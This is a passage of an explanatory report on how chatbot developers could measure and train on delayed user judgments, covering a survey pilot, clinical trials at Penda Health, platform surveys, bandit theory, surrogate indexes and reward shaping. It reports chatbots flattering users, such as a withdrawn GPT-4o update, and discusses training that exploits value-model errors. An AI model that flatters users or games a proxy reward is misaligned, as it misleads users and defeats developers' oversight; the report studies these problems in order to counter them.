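During the two-week pilot, BITE captured 182 conversations, and in 71 of them (39%) the user gave both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The participants used AI chatbots regularly and could earn up to $100, so ordinary users would probably respond less often. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and relationship advice was rare.

| Rating | Changed (of 71) | Went up | Went down |
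|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

On every question, most ratings that changed became less favorable, but the evidence is weaker than 71 pairs of ratings would suggest. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, which would be very strong evidence of a decline if the ratings were independent. But the reported p-value is 0.068, which is what the study's test gives when only four observations change and all four fall. The tests therefore seem to compare participants rather than conversations. Only the change in trust passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.045), and with five ratings tested, the chance that at least one would pass by luck could be as high as 25%.

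The interviews give a better idea of what a delayed judgment can detect. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently repeated it to colleagues by email, until one pointed out that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe that had looked useful, needed YouTube to make sense of it, and ended up with less food than expected, though she had not rated that conversation through BITE. She also said that answering the surveys had made her notice how often the chatbot affirmed her. Repeated surveys can therefore make people more critical, which may be good for them but means that their ratings no longer represent those of users who aren't surveyed.

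The pilot did not compare flattering answers with candid ones, so it can't show whether flattery loses more than other answers do.

### Phoning patients a week later

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, already phones patients eight days after a visit. The caller asks whether they feel better, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better," and whether they have since gone to another pharmacy or clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) used these calls to evaluate AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of likely mistakes. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. OpenAI funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

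Independent physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. For treatment, that is about seven fewer visits with an error per 100 visits.

The phone calls did not show a clear benefit. About 39% of patients answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap that small would have required about 24,000 answered calls in each group, and the margins of error imply that there were fewer than 5,000.

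The calls also showed that patients sought care elsewhere less often when a physician judged that they had received inappropriate medication (7.9%) than when they had received only appropriate medication (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think that patients' later behavior depended on whether they felt their need for medication had been met, regardless of whether they needed it. Someone who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold usually recovers and may credit the drug. A developer who treated not seeking care elsewhere as a sign of good care would have rewarded the worse prescriptions.

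The clinicians could also rate the tool's advice with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They rated 12.5% of its responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up. The response rate for the patients' phone calls was about three times as high, although the two groups and the effort involved were very different.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of nearly the same tool at Penda, which lost contact with only about 1% of 9,702 patients. The trial team achieved this by asking for consent before the visit, leaving out people who could not or did not want to be contacted, calling on days 3 and 14, and trying again every day when nobody picked up. For the main result, physicians rather than patients judged whether the treatment had failed, reviewing each reported problem without knowing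 whether the clinician had the tool.

| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | Call on day 8 | Calls on days 3 and 14 |
| Patients reached | About 39% | About 99% |
| Clinicians' work with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | More appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, fuller notes |
| Patients' outcomes with the tool | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% | 2.2% treatment failure, against 2.0% |

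After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They reached nearly everyone, so missing answers were not a problem, but about 98% of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, which left little room to detect a benefit from better care.

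In the trial, 826 patients also completed a satisfaction interview on the day of their visit, and the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Physicians saw an improvement in the notes, but neither the patients' immediate approval nor their condition two weeks later showed a corresponding improvement. The notes may have improved more than the care did. The care may also have improved in ways that matter only for the few patients who were seriously ill, or only after more than two weeks.

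### Asking viewers whether a video was worth it

Video platforms faced a version of this problem before chatbots did. YouTube says it learned in 2011 that a click doesn't mean someone watched the video, so in 2012 its recommendation system began to count watch time. But people can also spend hours watching videos and wish they hadn't. According to Fortune (2019), a spokeswoman said YouTube changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," which it measured partly through viewer surveys.

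YouTube surveys ask people to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and ask why if they give one or two. In a post about its recommendations, YouTube uses the term "valued watchtime" for time spent on videos that the viewer considers valuable. Only videos rated four or five stars count toward it, according to a passage from the post quoted in OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*. Facebook has similarly asked users whether a post was "worth your time."

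Arab News reports that YouTube used the answers to monitor quality and also to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently, and that it promoted those videos. A chatbot developer could use follow-up answers to build the same kind of predictor.

Viewers give a star rating after the video has ended, so it can show that they feel the video wasted their time, which clicks and watch time can't. But the rating usually comes too early to show that the video's advice was wrong. Arab News also mentions the concern that recommending what people find most gratifying can trap them in bubbles of misinformation and like-minded opinion. A viewer who believes a false claim may sincerely give the video five stars, just as users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave Claude more thumbs-up than average.

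### What to ask

A month later, it is better to ask users about something that has changed since the conversation than to ask "Was this helpful?", which they may answer by remembering how the conversation felt. The example questions below have not been validated as survey items.

| Question | Sample wording | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | "Knowing how it turned out, would you make the same decision again?" | Advice that led to a visibly bad result | Harm the person never noticed, and good advice followed by bad luck |
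| Goal progress | "You wanted to make up with your sister. Where does that stand now?" | Advice that felt good but changed nothing | Whether the advice caused the progress, and whether the goal was a good one |
| Reflective endorsement | "Reading this conversation again, is this how you want an assistant to help you? What would you change?" | Flattery, pressure or over-reliance, even if nothing went wrong | Flattery or false claims that the person still believes |

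The regret question resembles what Liang and colleagues measured when they let shoppers return a product after learning whether it met their requirement. The question works well for purchases, but regret over a decision that can't be undone is harder to interpret.

Asking users where things stand with their goals can reveal a problem that asking about regret would miss. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling them that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable each time. But over several weeks, the same answer can keep the user from facing the situation, even though they wouldn't regret any single conversation.

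Each of these questions should be asked with two others. The first is "Did you act on the advice?", because people who ignored the advice can't report on its consequences. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about a quarter of people who had discussed personal matters did not report following the advice. The second is "Have you found out yet whether it was right?", with "not yet" as a possible answer. Without it, a developer can't tell a user who is satisfied because the advice was right from one who never learned that it was wrong.

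### Signals that people leave without being asked

Some consequences leave a record that can be checked later. If a programmer accepts 200 lines from an AI coding tool, the tool can count how many are still in the project a week or a month later. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published a measure of this kind. Accepting the code is immediate approval. Deleting or rewriting it later takes effort, and programmers usually do it because they have learned something. The measure covers nearly every user of the tool because no one has to answer a survey.

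The share of an assistant's code that survives is a poor measure of quality by itself. Programmers delete good code when their plans change, and bad code stays in abandoned projects or goes unnoticed, as a security flaw can for years. But if the assistant's developer randomly assigns programmers to one of two versions, changes of plan should be about equally common in both groups. A difference in survival then reflects the difference between the versions, although undiscovered faults still go uncounted.

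Penda's records provided a similar signal: 6.0% of patients whose clinicians had the tool came back for an unplanned visit, compared with 6.2% of the others. This count did not depend on which patients answered the phone, but it missed those who went to another clinic. Personal advice rarely leaves such a record. For example, an assistant can't look up whether an apology was accepted.

### Follow-ups that users choose

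Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for the user's long-term well-being. The default assistant could stay as it is. Users would have to switch the mode on and choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what it is asked, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues give this as part of their answer to the charge of paternalism.

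Users who agreed would get follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would at first use the answers only to evaluate the assistant, and would train on them once they had been validated. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining questions about the user's specific decision with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks how satisfied people are with their lives overall. They recommend the established questionnaires for comparing groups in a study, which is sensible because one conversation about a job application will rarely change how someone feels about their whole life.

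Anderson and colleagues also discuss the objection that collecting later judgments is infeasible or intrusive. Follow-up answers will be sparse, biased and different for every subject, and a company that wants more of them has a reason to watch its users more closely. They agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that developers currently optimize for engagement and retention, which can also have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits. They call for measurements that are voluntary, minimal and designed to protect privacy.

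The reply is a good answer to the claim that doing nothing is the neutral choice, but it is weaker on bias, and making the mode voluntary probably adds to that bias. People who choose an assistant that challenges them already want to hear bad news, so their ratings may not show how other users would judge the same candor a month later. A developer could reduce this bias by inviting a random sample of all users, whichever mode they use, to answer follow-up questions, though those who accept would still differ from those who don't.

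The privacy objection depends heavily on how the developer decides when to ask. BITE needs to read conversations and email because it tries to detect when the user has acted. Penda calls on the eighth day, which requires a phone number and consent. A chatbot could also wait a fixed time, then show a question the next time the user opens it. Some users would be asked too early, but they could answer "not yet" and be asked again later. This timing is less precise, but it avoids most of the surveillance.

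### What developers have promised

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it reported that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run, beyond "whether you liked the answer in the moment." It added that less time spent in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked.

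The post doesn't define long-term usefulness, describe how OpenAI measures it or give any results. The only concrete measure it mentions is whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rates are weak evidence that a chatbot isn't flattering its users, since people were also more inclined to return to the flattering GPT-4o update and to the sycophantic chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested.

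OpenAI also introduced a pop-up that appears during long sessions and asks whether it's a good time for a break. Users can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful," and the second is another rating given at the end of a conversation.

The studies of Meta's AI characters and of Claude did not ask people again either. The Meta study measured engagement, and the Claude study could detect regret only in users who came back and expressed it. OpenAI's clearest example of delayed outcomes from real people is still the Penda study, which concerns a tool for clinicians. The August post includes no comparable figures for ChatGPT.

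## How can training use answers that are late, rare and noisy?

Even a well-designed follow-up survey gives a developer much less to train on than a thumbs-up button. The answers come weeks later, most users never reply, and each answer reflects many things besides the assistant's advice. The methods for handling this come mostly from medical statistics, web platforms and reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them use a small number of slow judgments to calibrate a faster signal.

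### What waiting costs

If an assistant has a million conversations a day and the developer asks about each one after 14 days, 14 million conversations take place before the first answer arrives. By then the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, so the first answers to a two-week survey about it would have arrived after it was gone. Those answers could still show what kinds of advice people regret, but they would be of little use for predicting how the next version behaves.

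Researchers study the price of waiting with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options and sees results only for those it chose. They measure its performance by "regret," the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best single option. (This is unrelated to the regret rate in the shopping study.)

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on whether each option's results always follow the same probabilities. If they do, delay adds a one-time loss. Suppose a developer is testing two versions of an assistant, one of which leads to a good outcome one percentage point more often, and 14 million conversations take place before the first answers arrive. During that time the developer has no reason to prefer either version, so about 7 million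 conversations go to the worse one, which causes about 70,000 extra bad outcomes. Once answers start arriving, the developer can quickly identify the better version, and there is little further loss.

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, designed an algorithm whose extra regret from delay has this form and matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. A better algorithm therefore can't avoid this regret if it learns nothing during the wait.

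Delay is more expensive when results can change arbitrarily over time. Joulani and colleagues handle this case by running several copies of a learning algorithm. A copy that has made a choice sits out until its feedback arrives, and another copy makes the next choice. With a delay of τ rounds, this takes τ + 1 copies, each of which learns from only a fraction of the n rounds. If one copy's regret would normally grow with the square root of the number of rounds, the total is

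(τ + 1) × √(n / (τ + 1)) = √(τ + 1) × √n

so the delay multiplies the regret. Later algorithms do better. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, the best possible regret in this setting is about √(KT) + √D, where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and D is the sum of all the delays. For a developer who chooses among ten options once a day for a year, with a 14-day delay, the older approach gives a bound of about 234, the newer one gives 132, and the bound without any delay is 60. (These figures ignore constant factors.)

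A chatbot falls somewhere between the two cases. One version's effects may be fairly stable, but each new version starts another 14-day wait, so a developer who releases one every month incurs the "one-time" penalty every month. The theory also covers feedback that arrives late, whereas most follow-up surveys are never returned.

Simulation, as used by Liang and colleagues, removes the wait. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, likewise trained a recommendation system on a model's predictions of how users would react. Developers who want to train on real outcomes need something informative to observe while they wait.

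### How many answers it takes

A standard formula gives the number of answers a developer needs from each of two groups to detect a difference between them:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table shows how quickly the required sample size grows as the difference shrinks. Its last column uses the response rate that Penda Health got by phoning its patients.

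| Difference (d) | Answers per group | People to ask per group at a 5% response rate | People to ask per group at a 39% response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 1,250 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 125,000 | 16,000 |

A small study can detect flattery's effect on immediate ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a gap of 0.54 standard deviations in ratings of emotional support, which takes about 54 answers per group to detect. Delayed effects are likely to be smaller because only some users learn how the advice turned out. If bad advice lowers ratings by 0.5 standard deviations among people who find out, and only a fifth of them do, the average drop is 0.1. The developer then needs 25 times as many answers to detect the effect as if everyone had found out.

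Analyzing only the people who found out can mislead, because a flattering assistant may affect who finds out, for example by discouraging users from getting a second opinion. The people who found out would then no longer be comparable across the two groups.

A service with a million conversations a day can easily send 31,400 invitations to each group, so comparing two versions is practical. Training takes more answers, because the developer needs to know which kinds of replies are better, not just which version is better overall. Liang and colleagues used 11,000 comparisons to train each chatbot for one narrow type of conversation. At a 5% response rate, collecting that many would take 220,000 survey invitations, even if every response supplied a complete comparison.

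### Who replies

Sending more survey invitations reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the people who reply and the people who don't. Suppose that 20% of users got bad advice and that 5% of all users answer the survey. If 9% of the badly advised users reply because they are angry, and 4% of everyone else does, 36% of the answers are complaints. If most of the badly advised users have stopped using the assistant, so that only 1% of them reply compared with 6% of everyone else, complaints make up 4% of the answers. Inviting ten times as many people would make either estimate more precise, but it would still be far from 20%.

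Randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant helps only if the version doesn't affect who replies. But flattered users are more willing to come back, so a survey shown when people next open the app may reach more users of the flattering version, including mildly dissatisfied ones.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem on web platforms in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that short experiments oversample very active users and can miss people who don't use the platform during the test.

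A developer can instead ask fewer people and try much harder to reach them. At the 99% follow-up rate that Agweyu and colleagues achieved in their medical trial, a developer needs to follow only about 1,590 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1. Each person costs more to reach, and people who agree to follow-up may differ from those who refuse. But the developer knows how many refused and can compare their conversations with those of the people who agreed.

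### Which answer gets the credit

A late rating usually follows many events. Someone who changes careers may have asked an assistant 40 questions over three months, talked to friends, taken a course and been lucky with an interviewer. If that person then rates the change highly, the developer has one rating and must divide the credit among the 40 replies and everything else that happened.

A single reply's effect on the final outcome can be hard to detect. Suppose the outcome is the sum of 100 independent, equally variable influences, and the reply is one of them. Improving the reply by one of its own standard deviations then improves the outcome by only a tenth of a standard deviation. This is the d = 0.1 case in the table, so the developer needs about 1,570 outcomes per group to detect the effect.

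Some harm also has no single cause. Anderson and colleagues give the example of repeated reassurance about romantic signals. They argue that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the time horizon grows, and that training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful. In practice, that is usually engagement or immediate approval.

Randomly assigning users to different versions shows which version is better, but not which replies made it better. To train on that result, a developer has to divide the credit among the replies in some other way.

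### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Medical researchers have long used early signals in place of slow outcomes, such as a tumor's size in place of a patient's survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such signals into a single prediction. For a chatbot, the method would work as follows:

1. The developer collects past data that include both early signals, such as whether users acted on the advice within a week, and the late outcome, such as whether they were glad of it after two months.
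2. A model learns to predict the late outcome from the early signals and the user's background. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
3. In a new experiment, the developer records only the early signals and computes each user's index.
4. The difference between the two groups' average index is the estimated long-term effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They could have estimated the program's effect on average employment over nine years from employment rates in the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-term data.

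*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. One is that the experiment assigned people fairly, which randomization ensures. Another is that the link between early signals and late outcomes is the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

The third assumption, called surrogacy, is the hardest to satisfy. It requires the early signals to capture everything about the treatment that affects the outcome. For a chatbot, if two similar users show the same early signals, knowing which version each one talked to must not help predict their outcomes.

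Flattery can easily violate this. Suppose 60% of users feel confident in their plan three days after a conversation. In past data, 70% of confident users were glad of the advice two months later, compared with 50% of the others, so the index predicts that 62% of all users will be glad. A new version raises the share of confident users to 80%, so the index predicts 66% and the developer releases it. But if the extra confidence came from flattery, confidence is a weaker sign that users will be glad later. If only 55% of the new version's confident users end up glad, the true figure for all users is 54%, a drop of eight points instead of the predicted gain of four.

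According to *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023), the assumption becomes more plausible as developers add more early signals. In this example, it would help to ask whether the user had checked the plan with anyone else or could name its main risk. However, developers can only use signals that past users also reported.

### When early signals point the wrong way

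Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) supports this with data from Netflix. Launch decisions made after two weeks of testing would have matched those made after two months in 95% of the experiments.

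The workshop identified changes to the quality of content as one of the main exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users | After one month, activity was higher on most measures | After two years, overall activity was lower |
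| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Time spent on the platform fell at first | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

Flattery is closer to clickbait than to most of the changes platforms test, because it makes an answer more appealing without making it better. The 95% agreement at Netflix therefore offers little reassurance to a developer trying to detect flattery. The platforms in the table also measure activity, and a flattering chatbot could increase long-term activity while giving worse advice. A chatbot developer would need data on outcomes in the user's life, which these platforms don't report.

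Sigerson and colleagues found that a complicated index often does little better than an "autosurrogate," the short-term version of the outcome. A platform might use visits in the first week to predict visits over six months. For a delayed rating of advice, the obvious autosurrogate is an immediate rating, which is the signal that delayed ratings are meant to replace. A rating after a week, from users who have already acted on the advice, would be better.

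Most of the workshop's participants preferred to estimate the link between early and late outcomes from experiments rather than ordinary usage data. People who use a service heavily in one month tend to do so in the next, partly because they have more free time, so ordinary data exaggerate the link. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on observational data sometimes got the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

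Learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has signals, and few companies have run that many. The experiments they have run are also a biased sample, because companies end obviously harmful tests early. For example, OpenAI was right to withdraw its GPT-4o chatbot update quickly, but as a result there are no data on how a month of using it would have affected users' decisions.

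### Optimizing can break the link

A surrogate can predict a later outcome well until someone tries to improve the surrogate itself. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform where users who are active on day 7 are usually also active on day 60. A team judged on day-7 activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would then rise without users forming the habit it used to indicate.

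Even without gaming, the wrong target can lead to poor decisions. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that when resources are limited, choosing whom to treat by their predicted gain on a surrogate can do worse than choosing at random, even if the treatment improves both the surrogate and the real outcome for everyone.

Suppose a developer can run a slower, more careful model for only half of all conversations, and that half of the conversations are about recipes and half are about personal decisions. The careful model raises immediate ratings by 0.4 points for recipes and 0.1 for personal decisions, but it raises the eventual benefit by 0.1 for recipes and 0.9 for personal decisions. If the developer assigns the careful model based on ratings, it goes to the recipe conversations, and each gains 0.1 in eventual benefit. Random assignment would produce an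 average gain of 0.5.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared such rules using real revenue data. Rules built on a surrogate index resembled those built on 18 months of revenue, while rules built directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison with true long-term revenue had little statistical power, so the index could be noticeably worse than it looked.

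### Early signals at Spotify

Spotify has deployed a method that keeps updating its prediction as signals arrive. The company wanted to recommend podcasts that people would return to over two months, but new shows don't have two months of data. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) noticed that most of the information about the two-month outcome arrives much earlier.

They defined a show's value as the number of days on which a listener returned during the 59 days after first trying it. From 200 established shows, their model learned the typical pattern of returns, how much shows differ and how the early days relate to the later ones. For a new show, the model starts with the typical pattern and adjusts it daily, giving more weight to the show's own data as more listeners and days accumulate.

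With enough listeners, the first eight days account for half of the variation in value between shows, and the first month accounts for 95%. The model also tracks its uncertainty, so the system keeps trying promising shows until the evidence rules them out.

In simulations on Spotify's data, McDonald and colleagues compared this system with one that used only an early signal, whether the listener came back the next day. The two did equally well for about a month. Then the simpler system stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that did well on day two but weren't the best over 60 days. A third system, which waited for complete 60-day results, made uninformed choices until those results arrived.

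*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald et al., 2025) reports a live test at Spotify involving hundreds of millions of users. The comparison system also aimed for long-term listening but learned only from people who had tried a show at least 60 days earlier. With the new method, recommendations of recently released shows led to nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation seen, and more than 50% more listening over the following 60 days. Across all shows, the number of days people listened rose by 7%, but first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

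Much of the gain depends on data from earlier shows. In simulations, when Zhang and colleagues replaced what the model had learned from that data with uninformative starting assumptions, it did about as badly as the system that waited.

This would be harder for a chatbot. Spotify's early signals are part of the outcome, because a day of listening in the first week counts toward the 60-day total. But a user's satisfaction with legal advice in the first week isn't part of winning the dispute six months later. Each podcast in the Spotify data also had at least 2,400 listeners, whereas an assistant usually gives a particular answer once. A developer would have to pool conversations by model version or type of request, and assume that flattery has the same consequences in the new version as in the old one.

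### Dividing credit within a conversation

Anderson and colleagues suggest training a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out for the user. The change in its prediction after each reply can serve as an immediate reward for that reply.

They recommend doing this through potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. When a conversation moves from state s to state s′, the assistant gets an extra reward of

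F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the value model's prediction in state s, and γ is the discount factor. The table applies this to a conversation with a user who is thinking of quitting a job to start a business. The value model predicts the probability that the user will still endorse the advice after a month. The conversation starts at Φ = 0.50, and γ is 1.

| What happens | Φ afterwards | Extra reward F | Reward from the outcome |
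|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks how long the user's savings would last | 0.60 | +0.10 | – |
| The assistant says the plan is brilliant | 0.45 | −0.15 | – |
| The assistant points out that the plan has no confirmed customers | 0.70 | +0.25 | – |
| A month later, the user endorses the advice | 0 | −0.70 | +1 |

By convention, Φ is 0 once the case is closed, so the last row has a large negative number. The extra rewards add up to −0.50, and the total reward is 0.50. If the user had rejected the advice, the total would have been −0.50. The gap between success and failure is 1, the same as without shaping.

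This happens because each prediction after the first is added once and subtracted once. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the state before the assistant's first reply, and nothing the assistant does can change it. Shaping therefore gives the assistant earlier feedback on which replies helped. A bad value model slows learning, but it doesn't change which behavior is best in the long run.

The guarantee depends on the last row. Most users won't answer the survey, and if the developer trains on their conversations anyway, the extra rewards in this example add up to 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. That total depends on the value model's final prediction, so the assistant earns the most reward by ending each conversation in whatever state the model rates highest. The value model is then a surrogate, with all the problems described above. A developer could keep the guarantee by training only on conversations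 with a known outcome, but would then have far fewer conversations to train on.

Shaping also can't correct a poor definition of success. Anderson and colleagues stress that it helps with credit assignment, but the developer still has to specify the long-term goal. If the goal is user endorsement after a month, and users endorse advice without noticing that it harmed them, shaping helps the assistant learn more efficiently to give that advice.

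### Judging a random few conversations carefully

In blog posts from 2015 and 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to train on judgments that are too slow or expensive to collect for every decision. Overseers thoroughly evaluate a small random sample of a system's decisions. They then train a model to predict how the rest would have been evaluated, and train the system on those predictions.

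The developer of a chatbot with a million conversations a day might follow up on one in 10,000. That gives 100 a day, few enough to contact each user several times, ask what happened and have an expert review the advice. Even at $50 a case, this would cost $5,000 a day. In 16 days, the developer would have enough answers to fill one of the groups in the earlier calculation for d = 0.1.

Choosing the conversations at random matters as much as evaluating them carefully, because the evaluated conversations then resemble the ones the model will later score. If the developer evaluated only conversations that users complained about, the model would learn to recognize complaints and might give high scores to harmful conversations that left users happy.

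Random samples contain few examples of rare harm. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, so evaluating 100 random conversations a day would turn up one such case roughly every 13 days. The developer can sample suspicious-looking conversations ten times as often as others, then count each as a tenth of a case when computing averages. The model then trains on more of the rare cases, and the averages remain correct.

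The careful evaluations can also show whether the predictions are still accurate. A standard statistical correction combines the two:

estimated quality = average prediction for all conversations + average of (actual − predicted) for the evaluated ones

Suppose the model predicts an average score of 4.2 for a new version of the assistant. For the conversations that the developer carefully evaluated, the model's predictions averaged 4.3 and the evaluations averaged 3.7. Subtracting this gap of 0.6 gives a corrected estimate of 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. If the gap widens from one version to the next, that suggests training is producing more replies that the model overrates, even if nobody knows what those replies have in common.

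Some delay remains. If careful evaluations take a month, the model that predicts them can learn only from versions of the assistant that are at least a month old, and new errors can spread in the meantime. The developer can limit the damage by optimizing less aggressively against the predictions between corrections. Meta's engineers were similarly cautious with their predictors of user behavior.

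### Which signals to pay for

Anderson and colleagues rank signals about long-term effects by what they cost to collect.

| Signal | What it measures | What the developer must collect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn markers (cheapest) | Whether a single reply does something that psychologists link to well-being | A score for each reply | The marker may not lead to better outcomes |
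| Value model | The predicted outcome of an unfinished conversation | Outcomes for enough conversations to train the model | Training can exploit its errors |
| Comparison of whole trajectories (most expensive) | Which of two complete courses of events turned out better | Outcomes for every trajectory compared | The labels are few and late |

Anderson and colleagues' examples of markers include whether a reply invites the user to see another person's perspective, whether it helps the user tolerate uncertainty instead of settling the question too early, and whether it separates emotional support from agreement. Another language model could score these on the day of the conversation. But the value of these markers depends on evidence that replies with these features help users, and Anderson and colleagues say that establishing this will take work across disciplines.

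Comparing whole trajectories avoids having to decide which reply deserves credit for an outcome. When one trajectory ends with less regret or more clarity than another, training favors everything the assistant did in it, including replies that made no difference or did some harm. Averaging out these errors takes many comparisons.

Delayed judgments and outcomes are also the only way to check signals that are available immediately. For example, a developer who has outcomes for a few thousand randomly chosen conversations can test whether replies that invite perspective-taking were followed by better results. A correlation wouldn't be enough, since users who respond well to such replies may have been more likely to do well anyway. The developer would also need to train a version of the assistant using this marker and track its users' outcomes. Sigerson and colleagues similarly conclude that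 even a few long experiments on web platforms are immensely valuable for checking a surrogate measure.

Anderson and colleagues propose separate targets for helpfulness, support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency, rather than combining all of this into a single score. They also propose explicit limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouraging escalation. With such limits, a high predicted outcome could not make up for a flattering reply, which matters most before real outcomes are available to correct the predictions.

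## Is a later judgment a better one?

Surrogate indexes, value models and careful reviews of a few conversations are all used to predict a later judgment sooner, on the assumption that the later judgment is correct. Someone who judges later knows more, but part of what they know is how things turned out, which may be luck, and by then they may also want different things.

### The same decision with two different results

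People rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know that chance played a part. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students had all the information the physician had, so the result was not evidence of whether the decision was sensible.

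The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four showed the bias.

These students read both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by showing each of its 692 participants only one version of the heart case. The gap grew to 1.36 points when the physician made the decision and 0.86 when the patient did. Most participants thought the outcome should count, and even the 44 who said it shouldn't rated the decision higher when it succeeded. The replication used a single medical scenario. Because every participant learned a result, it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure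 lowers them.

Outcome bias also affects whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose a deck of cards for them, with $20 for drawing a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck and won, then switched to the half-red deck and won again. In another, the fellow student made the same choices but lost both times. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests the unknown deck has few red ones. But of the students whose trust changed, 13 of 14 trusted the winner more and 12 of 15 trusted the loser less. An assistant that gives sound advice to an unlucky user could lose that user's trust in the same way.

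### Why the result is hard to ignore

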